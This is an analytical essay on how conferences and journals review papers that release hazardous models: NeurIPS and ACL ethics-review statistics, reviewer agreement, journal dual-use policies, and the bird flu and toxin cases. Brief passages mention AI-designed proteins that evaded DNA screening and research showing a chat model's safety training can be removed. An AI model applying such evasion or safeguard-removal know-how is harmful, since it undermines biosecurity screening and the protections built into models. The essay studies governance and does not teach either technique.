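Suppose a technical reviewer at NeurIPS in 2026 flags a paper on a voice-cloning model for "Deception and harassment". The paper goes to ethics reviewers, who each review up to five papers, mostly during two weeks in July. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), they check the flagged concern and the authors' safeguards, and look for problems the technical reviewer missed. They can suggest further safeguards or conclude there is no problem. The authors don't have to remove the risk completely.

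The authors, the technical reviewers and the area chair see the ethics reviewers' comments but not their names. NeurIPS calls the main reviews "the sole decision-making process", so ethics reviewers can only advise. The program chairs reserve rejection on ethical grounds for extreme cases.

NeurIPS is inconsistent about how serious an ethical problem has to be to justify rejecting a paper. On the 2026 review form, NeurIPS asks technical reviewers not to lower their score when they flag a paper, because a flag should mean concerns that "would constitute rejection if they are substantiated". In its call for ethics reviewers, it mentions rejection only for papers that have "grossly violated" the code of ethics. If an ethics reviewer confirms that the voice-cloning model would help fraudsters, and the authors plan to post it with a warning, the paper should be rejected under the form's wording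 but would probably be accepted under the call's, since the code's wording is only that authors "should" release such models with safeguards.

Ethics comments can also count against a paper without leading to a recorded ethical rejection. Technical reviewers may consider the comments and can lower their scores if they find them persuasive. Published counts of ethical rejections may therefore understate the influence of ethics review.

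At ACL conferences, ethics chairs first screen the flagged papers, and about 4% of all submissions have had a full ethics review in the past, according to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*. Each of those papers gets one ethics review, and each ethics reviewer gets at most two to four papers. The chairs can leave a short note for authors whose paper doesn't need a full review. ACL adds that an ethics committee should not discourage ordinary reviewers and area chairs from rejecting a paper over ethical concerns.

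### Outcomes on record

NeurIPS tried ethics review on a small scale in 2020, with an ethics adviser and 22 reviewers. According to the organisers' account, quoted in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021), they sent papers to ethics review only if they had both an ethics flag and strong technical reviews, and 13 did. They rejected four of these after a discussion that included the original reviewers and the program chairs, and accepted seven on conditions. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds that year. This seems to conflict with the organisers' account, unless Liu and colleagues meant the rule against rejecting a paper solely for its impact statement.

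| Venue | Papers in ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 250 | 8, all later accepted | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2021, datasets track | 10 flagged | unpublished | 1, in part |
| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 81 flagged, 31 with confirmed issues | unpublished | unpublished; ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 |
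| NAACL 2021 | 113 | 7, of which 6 later accepted | at least the seventh of these |
| ACL, 2024 report | 56 | unpublished | 4 recommended |

Ethical rejections fell from four among 13 papers to one among 250 partly because in 2021 NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including many that would have failed on technical grounds. It accepted 16% of its 265 flagged papers, or about 42. Counting only those and the one ethical rejection, the chairs blocked one paper in 43, still far below four in 13. They imposed conditions on roughly one in five of the flagged papers they accepted.

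According to Samy Bengio and colleagues, the chairs made the single main-track rejection partly because they thought the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. By that logic, chairs should usually give conditional acceptance to a paper that releases a model carelessly, because putting a download behind an access form takes very little time.

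At NAACL in 2021, the ethics chairs made recommendations only on papers that the track chairs were not planning to reject. NAACL reports that, of 30 such papers, they recommended accepting 11 as they stood, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) puts the number of conditional acceptances at seven. The gap doesn't show that the program chairs overruled the ethics chairs, who covered the industry and demonstration tracks as well as the main one. Some of the papers may also have been rejected for technical reasons.

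In the 2022 datasets track at NeurIPS, the ethics chairs rated two of the 31 confirmed issues as minor, 25 as serious and four as severe. They recommended rejection or conditional acceptance only for the four severe cases, and sent written justifications to the area chairs. Luccioni and colleagues report that the track chairs made the final decisions, but do not give the outcomes.

The NeurIPS post on 2023 covers flags and reviewers but not outcomes, and the conference does not seem to have published outcomes for 2024 or 2025. In its 2026 call, NeurIPS mentions past rejections without giving a number, and says that the committee gave those authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

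ACL asks its ethics chairs to record how many papers they reviewed, how many they accepted on conditions, and whether each rejection was purely ethical or also scientific. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs report that 391 papers were flagged and 75 of them needed a full review. One reviewer and one chair then reached a verdict on each of 56 papers. They found no issue in one, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and the committee recommended rejecting the other four. At NeurIPS in 2021, by contrast, both ethics reviewers saw no issue in about a third of the papers that had two reviews. Filtering papers first saves the reviewers' time, but chairs who have just chosen a paper for review may be slow to conclude that nothing is wrong with it.

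### What authors have to change

Samy Bengio and colleagues describe what ethics reviewers usually recommended in 2021. In many cases reviewers only asked authors to think about an issue and discuss it in the paper. In others they asked for new experiments, a different dataset, better documentation, or restrictions on distributing data or code. The table sorts these requests by what the authors would have to change and shows what each would do to a downloadable model.

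| What changes | Examples | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| discussion | a longer passage on misuse or limitations | none |
| documentation | a description of the dataset or model, details of ethical approval | none, though users know more about it |
| the research | another dataset, extra experiments, removing an experiment | authors may have to train a new version, but the old file still exists |
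| distribution | limits on who receives data or code | fewer people obtain the files, if the authors have not already posted them |

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss an issue in 49 reviews (51%) and to take steps to reduce the harm in 26 (27%). They asked for additions to the paper in 64 reviews (67%) and for removals in six, including one request to remove an example of an attack.

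Authors could sometimes meet a request to reduce harm by adding text to the paper. One reviewer of a paper on a privacy attack wrote that the authors would ideally have a defence ready when they published the attack, but otherwise asked for a fuller discussion of possible protections.

Samy Bengio and colleagues list models that generate convincing fake text, faces or voices among the most common concerns, and classify them under "a lack of sufficient reflection". When the chairs define the problem as a lack of thought, adding text to the paper is an obvious remedy, but an extra paragraph would do nothing about a model that anyone can download.

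The organisers who describe their conditions mention impact statements, problematic datasets, approval for research on people, and the terms of service of websites that authors took data from. None mentions a condition on releasing a model's weights. The 2021 chairs do not say what their eight conditions were, so one could have covered weights.

Of the reviews Liu and colleagues quote, the one closest to such a condition concerns a paper with possible uses in surveillance. The ethics reviewer asked the authors to add recommendations on how researchers in the area could work responsibly, including a "protocol for sharing models". These recommendations would have advised other researchers without restricting how the authors shared their own model. Liu and colleagues did not count how often reviewers raised the sharing of models, and the reviews of 215 rejected papers are not public. The ACL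 guidance goes further in its sample review, where the best the authors can do is promise not to release the model, but the example is invented.

### How often two ethics reviewers agree

In 2021, 202 flagged papers at NeurIPS received two ethics reviews each. For 61% of them, at least one reviewer marked the paper as having no ethical issue, and in 42% of those cases the other reviewer disagreed. For 82% of the papers, at least one reviewer said the authors had not acknowledged the ethical issue, and in 43% of those cases the other thought they had acknowledged it adequately.

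Those percentages are easier to judge next to what chance alone would produce. Across all the papers, reviewers ticked "no issue" about 48% of the time. Two people who answered at random at that rate would agree on about half of the papers:

0.48 × 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 0.50

The next table does the same for both questions. It assumes that every reviewer answered yes or no.

| Question | Both say yes | Split | Both say no | Agreement | Agreement by chance |
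|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper have an ethical issue? | 39% | 26% | 35% | 74% | 50% |
| Have the authors acknowledged it? | 18% | 35% | 47% | 65% | 54% |

The reviewers' agreement on whether a problem existed was about halfway between chance and perfect. Their agreement on whether the authors had acknowledged it was only a little better than chance. The second result is less reliable because some reviewers seem to have ticked the boxes loosely. Neither reviewer saw an issue in 35% of papers, yet at least one complained in 82% of papers that the authors had not acknowledged the issue. So in at least 17% of papers, a reviewer complained about an unacknowledged issue when neither reviewer had seen one.

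This matters for a hazardous model because the authors' discussion of misuse is often the main thing an ethics reviewer has to assess. If two specialists can't agree on whether that discussion is adequate, the verdict will depend on who reads it. Samy Bengio and colleagues thought better guidance would help. They also found that the checklist's pointers to relevant passages were not enough, so reviewers had to read whole papers in a short time.

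NAACL asked ethics reviewers who disagreed to discuss the paper with each other. ACL assigns only one ethics reviewer per paper. This avoids disagreements, but ACL doesn't find out when a second specialist would have decided differently.

### How authors reply

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews that Liu and colleagues read, and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. That sample makes the process look better than it was, because it consists mostly of accepted papers. Across all 452 ethics reviews that year, authors replied to 140, or 31%. If the two studies counted replies the same way, authors answered only about 24% of the reviews outside the public sample. Authors whose papers were likely to be rejected had less reason to reply.

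Teams that agreed with ethics reviewers often promised to add text to their papers. One team, which had developed an algorithm for model extraction (reconstructing a model by sending it queries), wrote that they were "in complete agreement" about the dangers and would include the discussion in the final version. Another team agreed to replace the withdrawn Tiny Images dataset and explained that they had used it only because an earlier conference paper had.

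Authors also defended their work. They pointed to its benefits in 15 replies, corrected the reviewer in 11, and cited other papers to justify their choices in six. In 12 replies, they narrowed the situations in which the work would apply. One team wrote that they hoped researchers would use their model but "actively do not want" anyone to use it in production.

In 14 reviews, ethics reviewers themselves defended the paper by noting that the issue affected a whole field. One reviewer accepted that people could misuse image generators, but thought the concern was not particular to the paper's method and should not prevent acceptance. Another reviewed a paper whose model needed a great deal of data. According to the reviewer, the authors had replied that every other approach did too, and the reviewer wrote that this did not address the core issues.

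The reviewer of the image generator paper had a fair point, because rejecting one paper out of hundreds on the same technique would be arbitrary. But the argument is weaker for releasing a model than for publishing a method. Many papers may describe similar image generators while only a few teams release one that is good at imitating real people, and an ethics reviewer can ask each team about its own release.

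NeurIPS checks few of the promises that authors make to ethics reviewers. According to Liu and colleagues, it verifies that authors have followed the reviewers' recommendations before accepting a paper only when the acceptance is conditional. In 2021, NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers. The other 34 or so flagged papers it accepted either needed no changes, or NeurIPS trusted the authors to make them.

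### Teaching authors or blocking papers

Samy Bengio and colleagues describe the aim of ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive". For this reason, NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers in 2021, even papers with no chance of acceptance, and NAACL did the same. Authors whose papers are rejected on technical grounds can still use the comments in the next version. If only likely acceptances were reviewed, most authors would get no ethics feedback.

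Organisers also doubt that they could punish fairly. The NAACL ethics chairs argue that papers are not simply ethical or unethical, and that no practical process would catch all the bad ones, so a punitive process would be counterproductive. Luccioni and colleagues point out that laws and ethical standards differ between countries, and would rather educate authors about harms and dual uses than penalise them for important technical work. Ethics reviewers disagree with each other, so if a single reviewer could block a paper, rejection would often depend on which reviewer the software had picked.

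The NAACL program chairs went further and concluded that a conference committee is the wrong body to judge ethics. By the time it sees a study, the work is finished, and the conference has weeks to settle questions that a university ethics board might discuss with researchers for months. The chairs wanted universities' ethics boards and legal departments to do most of this work. That is sensible for experiments on people, but hazardous models could go unreviewed because a university board may never see the project.

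The argument against a purely educational ethics review is that it influences the authors' next project, while the danger comes from the model they have already built. A team can learn a great deal from the review and still post the weights, and it may learn nothing, since nobody has to reply. The NAACL ethics chairs similarly say that if researchers violated people's privacy when collecting data, nothing they write in an ethics section can put that right. The same applies to a fraud model that is already online. A review that ends with an added paragraph could also reassure readers too much, as Prunkl and colleagues worried impact statements would.

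The small number of ethical rejections doesn't necessarily mean that ethics reviewers are powerless. Some authors may drop a dangerous project or withhold a model because they expect objections, and rejection figures would not include these cases. A higher rejection rate also might not protect anyone, because authors can post a model even if a conference rejects their paper.

Blocking papers also restricts research. Computational Complexity's author warned of "a fine line" beyond which a conference rejects papers because it dislikes their questions or results, and could not tell what criteria NeurIPS had used for its four rejections in 2020. Bender's *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process* recounts a dispute over a 2019 paper that predicted prison sentences from the charges in Chinese court records. The system was meant as an independent check on judgments.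 Critics said that algorithms might not be suitable for decisions about a person's freedom at all. Two other researchers replied that academic freedom should count in such cases and that the field should default to the most permissive position because its members hold such different values.

Bender, who co-chaired the NAACL ethics committee, answers that publication venues have the job of judging quality, and that ethical practice and scientific validity almost never conflict. She wants review to educate authors as well as screen papers. Her claim about ethics and validity is strongest for data, where careless collection often also produces bad science. It is weaker for hazardous models. A study showing that anyone can remove a chat model's safety training may be excellent science, but the modified model may still be dangerous to share.

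Conferences have options besides simply accepting or rejecting a paper. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM considered a study that had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the committee debated at length, then published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Such a statement warns readers about a paper's methods, but on a paper that releases a dangerous model, it would also help fraudsters find the model.

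Conditional acceptance suits a released model better. Authors have a strong incentive to comply, and the condition need not change the paper's question, method or results. At NAACL, a paper that had not met its conditions by the final deadline could not appear in the programme. An area chair at NeurIPS could require authors to put a model behind an access form and then open the link to check, but the link would not show how many people had already downloaded the model.

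## Journal dual-use policies and papers published with something withheld

A program chair who is worried about a model can reject the paper, accept it on conditions or accept it unchanged. Some life science journals have tried another option, publishing the paper without the part a criminal would need. Editors have rarely managed this, and the best-known attempt, with two papers on bird flu, failed within months. The idea has since spread to AI papers.

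### How an editor handles a paper of concern

Life science editors use the term "dual-use research of concern" for papers that worry them. The term comes from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel the US government created in 2005, which defines it as life science research that "can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that someone could directly misuse to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), who both sat on the board for its first nine years, credit the definition with excluding most of biology, such as cancer research. But they think "reasonably anticipated" is too subjective for most scientists, referees and editors to apply.

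Journals with a dual-use policy usually start by asking authors whether their own work raises concerns. *Science* and *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, ask authors to identify possible research of concern and warn them that editors may consult security experts, according to the editors' magazine Science Editor. Referees can also flag concerns. The American Society for Microbiology's journals put checkboxes for this on their review forms, and if a referee ticks one, the editor must make sure someone has considered security before the journal makes a decision.

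So far this resembles the ethics flag at a conference, but the editor's next steps differ. Imperiale and Casadevall report that the microbiology society's journals have a set procedure for such manuscripts and can call on many specialists in microbiology and safety. Springer, a large scientific publisher, says in *Dual Use Research of Concern* that it may commission a peer review solely to assess the risk of misuse. It declines a paper unless the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks, and it may correct, retract or remove an article that is already published.

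Science Editor lists milder options than refusing a paper. An editor can publish it as it stands, cut the harmful details and publish the rest, or add a commentary that puts the work in context.

Whether these policies cover a hazardous model depends on the kind of model. The board's definition covers life science research, including "products, or technologies", so a model that designs toxins could qualify but a voice-cloning model would not. Springer lists biosecurity, nuclear and chemical threats as examples and leaves the list open, so an editor there could apply the policy to a model that enables fraud, though none of the examples involve fraud.

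Government rules have been narrower. The US policies of 2012 and 2014 cover research with 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page by the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). Training a model doesn't involve handling any of those agents. A 2024 policy recommended that institutions voluntarily review computational models that could directly enable the design of a new pathogen or toxin. In May 2025 a presidential order directed officials to revise or replace that policy, and Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) reported in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that no new version had appeared when they wrote. Journal editors therefore have little official guidance on what counts as a dangerous model.

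In September 2025 the World Health Organization brought together major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to compare how they handle dual-use research. According to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, they already used author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating difficult cases. They described AI as one of their challenges, and concluded that publishers needed more expertise in emerging fields and stronger management of sensitive data and code.

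According to *Between Scylla and Charybdis* (Bezuidenhout and Morrison, 2016), the reports that shaped dual-use policy in the 2000s dealt with the danger of published articles and paid little attention to raw data, databases and repositories. A model's weights are usually in a repository, so an editor following the older approach could remove a paragraph from the methods section and leave in the link to the weights.

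### How many journals have a policy

David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed a random sample of 400 life science journals about dual-use manuscripts, and 155 replied. Twelve of those journals (7.7%) had a written policy on such manuscripts, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed one in the previous five years (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*).

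The replies also showed how unfamiliar the idea was. One editor had never heard the term "dual use", despite having reviewed manuscripts that turned out to be dual use. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

Editors whose journals had a dual-use policy were probably more willing to answer, so 7.7% may be too high. If none of the 245 journals that didn't answer had a policy, the share would be 3%.

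A newer count gives much higher figures. In 2025 Hurst and Bobier examined the editorial policies of top life science and AI journals, chosen partly by citation rankings. About half of the life science journals had a relevant policy, compared with 22% of the AI journals.

The two counts aren't comparable enough to measure growth, because Resnik drew a random sample, while Hurst and Bobier looked at prominent journals, which have more staff and more reason to expect trouble. For hazardous models, the gap between biology and AI journals matters more than the trend. About half of leading biology journals have a dual-use policy, compared with about one in five leading AI journals. Many fraud models, fake-face generators and chat models without refusals would go to the AI journals, if they were submitted to a journal at all.

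### From the 2003 statement to the bird flu papers

Journals began to adopt dual-use policies after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, when scientists and some politicians asked whether research papers could help terrorists. The American Society for Microbiology urged the National Academy of Sciences to bring together publishers, scientists, security experts and government officials, according to a copy of the editors' statement hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. In 2003 the editors of 23 journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, proposed an extra review of potentially harmful papers before publication.

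Many other journals took up the proposal. Bezuidenhout and Morrison wrote in 2016 that no journal had yet rejected a paper on security grounds, and *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* (2020) found that journals and referees rarely do so.

Journal editors have sometimes been reluctant to withhold dangerous information. In 2005 the US health department asked *PNAS* not to publish a paper on how a terrorist could poison the American milk supply. The paper was meant to show how to protect the supply. *PNAS* published it anyway, arguing in an editorial that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry makes people safer in the long run.

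In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, submitted papers on bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Each team had changed the H5N1 virus so that it spread more easily between ferrets, which the researchers used as a model for mammals. The US government sent the papers to its biosecurity board, whose members had security clearance. That December all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key details and share them only with researchers who needed them.

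The journals and the researchers had no legal duty to comply, but they agreed. *Science* did so on the condition that the government write a transparent plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked. In the meantime, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, paused their work on the virus for 60 days.

No such plan emerged. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government asked the board to review revised manuscripts with more information about how the viruses spread, and the board reversed its advice. *Nature* published its paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published the other later that year. The Congressional Research Service, in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, describes both as modified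 versions. Imperiale and Casadevall say both appeared with full information, so the main modification was not a cut.

Accounts of the reversal give different reasons. The board's consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. But one member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that the board had also found redaction unworkable, because there was no good international system for passing the details to those who needed them and "no agency was willing to take it on". Imperiale and Casadevall blame American law, because a 1985 Reagan administration directive lets researchers publish fundamental research freely unless the government classifies it. Officials therefore had to choose between open publication and classifying the research.

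Classifying the bird flu papers was impractical because both teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories, and the government could not have classified the Dutch team's research. Export controls might have allowed an option between classification and full publication, but it was unclear whether a scientist abroad would need an export licence to receive the withheld details, or who would have to apply for it.

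The 1985 directive applies to the government, though, so a journal can still choose to withhold part of a paper. Berns described a more lasting obstacle. Somebody has to store the withheld material and judge every request for it for years, and in 2012 nobody wanted to do this.

After that, journals normally published disputed papers in full. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) lists the disputed papers on the 1918 influenza virus, bird flu and making horsepox virus in the laboratory, and in each case the editors and their advisers eventually favoured publication. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, editors usually asked authors for more detail about their safety precautions and often printed an editorial about the value of the work. Conference ethics reviewers make a similar request when they ask authors for another paragraph on misuse.

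### The toxin paper without its sequence

In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* received a report of a new type of botulinum toxin that the available antisera, the antibody treatments for botulism, did not seem to neutralise. Anyone with the toxin's genetic sequence could have made it with standard techniques. The journal published the paper without the sequence and promised to keep it confidential until an antidote was available.

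Because of this decision, other laboratories could not check the finding or start on a treatment. When researchers eventually tested the toxin, existing antisera neutralised it, so the danger was much smaller than the paper had implied.

Imperiale and Casadevall argue that withholding the sequence was responsible given what the editors knew at the time, but that it delayed the work showing the toxin was less dangerous than feared. If the toxin had been as dangerous as it seemed, they argue, withholding the sequence would have delayed the antidote as well. The journal had also made release of the data conditional on an antidote, which other researchers would have found harder to develop without the data.

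Withholding a hazardous model has the same cost, which an outside custodian can reduce by giving the files to selected researchers.

### What editors can hold back from an AI paper

The dangerous part of the toxin paper was a single sequence. A paper about a model has several parts that authors or editors could withhold, and withholding each one protects against a different risk.

| Held back | What a misuser would still need | What other researchers lose |
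|---|---|---|
| the weights | training data, skill and computing power to build a similar model | they cannot run the model or test its safeguards |
| the training data | another suitable dataset | they cannot retrain the model or look for errors in the data |
| the model's outputs, such as a list of designed molecules | the model, or one like it | they cannot test the designs |
| part of the method | the knowledge to fill the gap | they cannot repeat the work |

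A paper can also be hazardous because of its main finding, which no editor can remove. In 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a paper by Urbina and others showing that a machine learning model could be repurposed to design new, highly toxic molecules. Withholding the designs would deny readers a ready-made list, but they would still learn that a model could produce one. The paper was meant to warn of that possibility so that chemists, regulators and software companies could prepare for it.

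It is unclear how serious that finding is. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) listed the AI abilities that matter most for biosecurity and wrote that researchers had explored the design of more toxic molecules only computationally. A program may wrongly predict that a molecule is poisonous, and someone would still have to make the substance. Editors therefore have to judge such papers without measurements of the hazard.

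*Science* published a paper in 2025 that had a more obvious part to withhold. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. According to Hanke and colleagues, the research showed that AI tools could design proteins that work like a known dangerous protein but differ enough in sequence to get past the software. The researchers also showed that developers could update the software to catch these proteins, which did not have sufficient activity in laboratory tests.

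IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, reportedly holds the sensitive material from the *Science* paper and controls it through tiered access, in which the amount applicants receive depends on who they are and why they need it. A developer of screening software might need the actual sequences, while a student checking the statistics might need only a summary of the results.

If the arrangement works as reported, it fills the gap that made the bird flu plan fail, because a third party has agreed to hold the files and answer requests. The authors also no longer have to judge applications from strangers or friends, or keep the system going after the project's funding ends, jobs they might do badly. The paper was well suited to this arrangement because the people who most need the material are the relatively few who write or run screening software, and a custodian can check that an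 applicant is one of them.

A chat model that no longer refuses harmful requests would be harder to share this way. Thousands of researchers could give a plausible reason for wanting one, and a custodian would have little basis for choosing among them. As with any gated release, an approved researcher could also leak the file.

Developers can also leave dangerous data out of a model's training. The usual example is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, which its developers released openly after excluding risky data. No editor could have asked for this at the review stage, because the developers would have had to train the model again. Nobody controls who gets Evo 2, because the developers relied on excluding the data instead.

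Hanke and colleagues report that leaving viral sequences out of the training data makes biological models worse at tasks that involve viruses, such as predicting the effect of a mutation. But people can fine-tune an open-weight model on viral data and recover some of that ability. The protection therefore depends on how hard the missing data is to find and how much expertise the fine-tuning takes. It will hold back a casual user more than a well-equipped laboratory, which might not need the model.

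| Paper or model | What was at issue | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|
| bird flu papers, 2012 | details of how the virus changed | nobody; the journals published in full |
| botulinum toxin, 2013 | the toxin's sequence | the journal promised to keep it confidential |
| toxic molecules, 2022 | the designs, and the finding that a model could produce them | nobody controls the finding, which is in print |
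| AI-designed proteins, 2025 | material that could help someone evade screening | IBBIS, reportedly |
| Evo 2 | risky training data | nobody; the developers released the model openly |

These cases are rare. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models, which found that fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. The rest may not have needed one, since most biological models pose no substantial risk. But many developers publish without peer review, so no editor can ask them about safeguards.

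### Why conferences cannot simply copy the method

Journals have no fixed deadline for deciding on a paper, and this mattered in the bird flu case. About five months passed between the board's first vote and the publication of the *Nature* paper, and *Science* took longer. During those five months the authors revised their manuscripts, officials held international meetings and the board changed its mind. Most ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2026 had two weeks, so a conference would have had to decide based on the board's first advice.

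The bird flu case also shows how much work this approach takes. A board of 23 people with security clearance reviewed two papers twice. If NeurIPS reviewers flagged inappropriate applications at the same rate in 2025 as in 2023, they flagged about 130 main-track papers. Someone would have to find the hazardous models among them, and volunteers with a fixed deadline could not spend months on each paper.

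The numbers are more manageable in biology. Holtcamp describes two attempts to estimate how much research would need a closer look. One team screened 3,444 annual progress summaries that researchers had sent to the US National Institutes of Health and flagged 2.9%, about 100. Another screened 734 research registrations and flagged 1.6%, about 12, as possible research of concern. That team reviewed the 12 in detail and concluded that none could readily be used to harm the public. The microbiologist Richard Ebright took figures like these as proof that oversight would not bring science to a stop.

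Those counts come from biology proposals and reports from before 2012, so they don't provide an estimate for AI. They do show that a first screen produces many false alarms, which specialists then have to clear. Conferences also get many false alarms but have fewer specialists to clear them.

Most journals do not have the specialists either. Casadevall, Dermody and colleagues (2015), in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, noted that very few journals had editors with experience of dual-use research. The microbiology society is unusual because dangerous microbes are its subject. The National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017) said that editors had no established way to get advice from US government experts. Imperiale and Casadevall had called for a national board to help journals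 decide, and a year later they noted that none existed.

Some of the information needed to judge a paper's risks is secret. Holtcamp gives the example of a study in the *Journal of Virology* whose authors had made a more dangerous strain of mousepox, a virus that does not harm people. The technique might also have worked on smallpox. The authors and editors would have needed to know who might have smallpox to judge how much that mattered, and that information was classified.

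A custodian also needs money, staff and expertise in the hazard. IBBIS is a plausible choice for protein sequences because biosecurity is its field, but it would have no special skill in judging who should have a voice-cloning model. Other fields would need their own custodians, and somebody would have to keep funding them for years after the papers came out.

Funders can make it harder for authors to decide what to withhold. Bezuidenhout and Morrison quote two policies of the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. One requires institutions to manage the risk that others will misuse the research. The other asks researchers to make their data available "with as few restrictions as possible". A biologist could follow both by sharing everything except the dangerous part, but has to decide alone which part that is. Researchers who build hazardous models face a similar conflict under the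 NeurIPS code of ethics.

A journal's decision doesn't bind other publishers, however good its advisers are. Imperiale and Casadevall note that authors can take a refused paper to a predatory journal, which will print almost anything for a fee, or post it as a preprint. This weakens refusal more than redaction, because authors who want the prestige of publishing in *Science* have a reason to accept a custodian for their files, and they lose that reason if *Science* rejects the paper.

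### What virologists and model builders object to

Virologists have worked under dual-use rules longer than anyone else who now faces them, and many doubt that the rules should cover computer models. In *Virologist Opinions*, Walsh and Gronvall (2025) analysed 20 interviews from mid-2024, 19 of them with academic virologists in the United States. Almost no interviewees wanted a list of experiments that researchers should never run on a computer.

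Their reasons varied. Some thought that the real risk begins in the laboratory, where safety rules already apply. Others questioned whether AI would be better than nature at making pathogens more dangerous, or why an attacker would use a model when existing pathogens are deadly enough. A few would accept limits in particular cases, such as running some experiments only where access is restricted.

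Most of the people Walsh and Gronvall asked wanted laboratory evidence before they would believe that a model could design a new pathogen, and none thought that computer results alone would be enough. But modelling papers often have no laboratory results, and if a journal editor asked for the pathogen to be made as proof, that would create the danger the editor wants to prevent. Experiments with harmless stand-in organisms could settle some cases, as Hanke and colleagues suggest. Otherwise the editor has to either restrict a model based on a prediction or allow its release because nobody has shown that it works. Allowing release is hard to defend when the model's weights will be published, since the first convincing evidence might come from someone who has already downloaded them.

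Walsh and Gronvall's interviews are a small sample. They approached 84 people and interviewed 21, one of whom they left out because of limited experience with virology research. Most of the interviewees knew little about current AI policy, many expected to change their minds, and the interviews took place before many of the models now in use existed. The interviewees' complaint about vague terms still applies. They objected that nobody had defined a "novel pathogen", and a journal that asks authors whether their model could design one will receive different answers about the same model.

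Virologists are also divided over the older rules. Ebright told Holtcamp that pathogen researchers left to themselves "will disregard the public interest", and thought nobody should have done the bird flu experiments. Imperiale and Casadevall believe such research is essential for preparing for new diseases, and cite surveys in which young scientists said they might avoid the field because of the long dispute. An editor who asks two virologists about the same paper may therefore get opposite advice, just as ethics reviewers at conferences often disagree.

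Nearly 200 leading protein designers acknowledged in a public statement that others could misuse their tools, according to Hanke and colleagues. Pannu and colleagues report that more than 100 people, many of them academic developers, signed voluntary commitments to test models for serious security problems before release. The commitments do not require developers to withhold a model that fails.

The main complaint on developers' behalf is that requirements imposed at publication come too late. Most biological models come from universities and other research institutes, where a small team may have spent its whole budget by the time it submits a paper. The team may then be unable to pay for testing the model for dangerous abilities or adding safeguards, and competitors may publish first. Hanke and colleagues think it would be fairer to tell developers what is expected before they begin than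 to impose strong requirements at publication. Pannu and colleagues want any limits to be narrow and to focus on abilities that could lead to a pandemic, so that ordinary models can circulate freely.

The fairness of a late demand depends on what the editor asks for. Retraining a large model without certain data could cost as much as building it, and few academic teams could afford that for one paper. Handing the weights to a custodian costs very little, if a custodian exists and the authors haven't already posted them.

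## What review can change once the preprint and weights are public

An editor can send weights to a custodian, and a conference can require an access form, but only if the authors haven't already released the weights. The NeurIPS rule that allows preprints doesn't mention models, so authors can post the weights at any time.

### How long a model is public before an ethics reviewer sees the paper

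Suppose a team posted its preprint and weights on 6 May 2026, the NeurIPS deadline for full papers. The table combines dates from the conference calendar and the call for ethics reviewers.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Days the weights have been public |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | authors submit the paper | 0 |
| 6 July | main ethics review period starts | 61 |
| 20 July | main ethics review period ends | 75 |
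| 22 July | authors see their reviews | 77 |
| 13 August | last late ethics reviews | 99 |
| 24 September | authors learn the decision | 141 |
| 6 November | final version due | 184 |

An ethics reviewer would normally start no earlier than two months after the release, and the authors would not see any comments for another two weeks. The program chairs decide after almost five months. A team can also post its model well before the deadline. Weights that went online on 1 March would have been public for 127 days when ethics review began.

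NeurIPS has good reasons to allow preprints. A preprint lets authors prove when they had a result and lets other researchers use the work months earlier. Most papers are harmless, so a ban would delay a lot of research to slow the release of a few dangerous models.

At NeurIPS, "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review may break the anonymity policy, because reviewers could learn who wrote it. Under this policy, a team could get into trouble for promoting its fraud model on social media, but not for quietly posting it.

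Anonymity also makes it hard for reviewers to find out whether a model is already public. NeurIPS forbids them to try to identify authors, for instance by searching arXiv, and ethics reviews generally follow the same anonymity rules. Searching a hosting site for the model would probably reveal the account that posted it, and authors don't have to cite their own preprint. An ethics reviewer who follows the rules may therefore recommend gated release for a model that anyone can already download.

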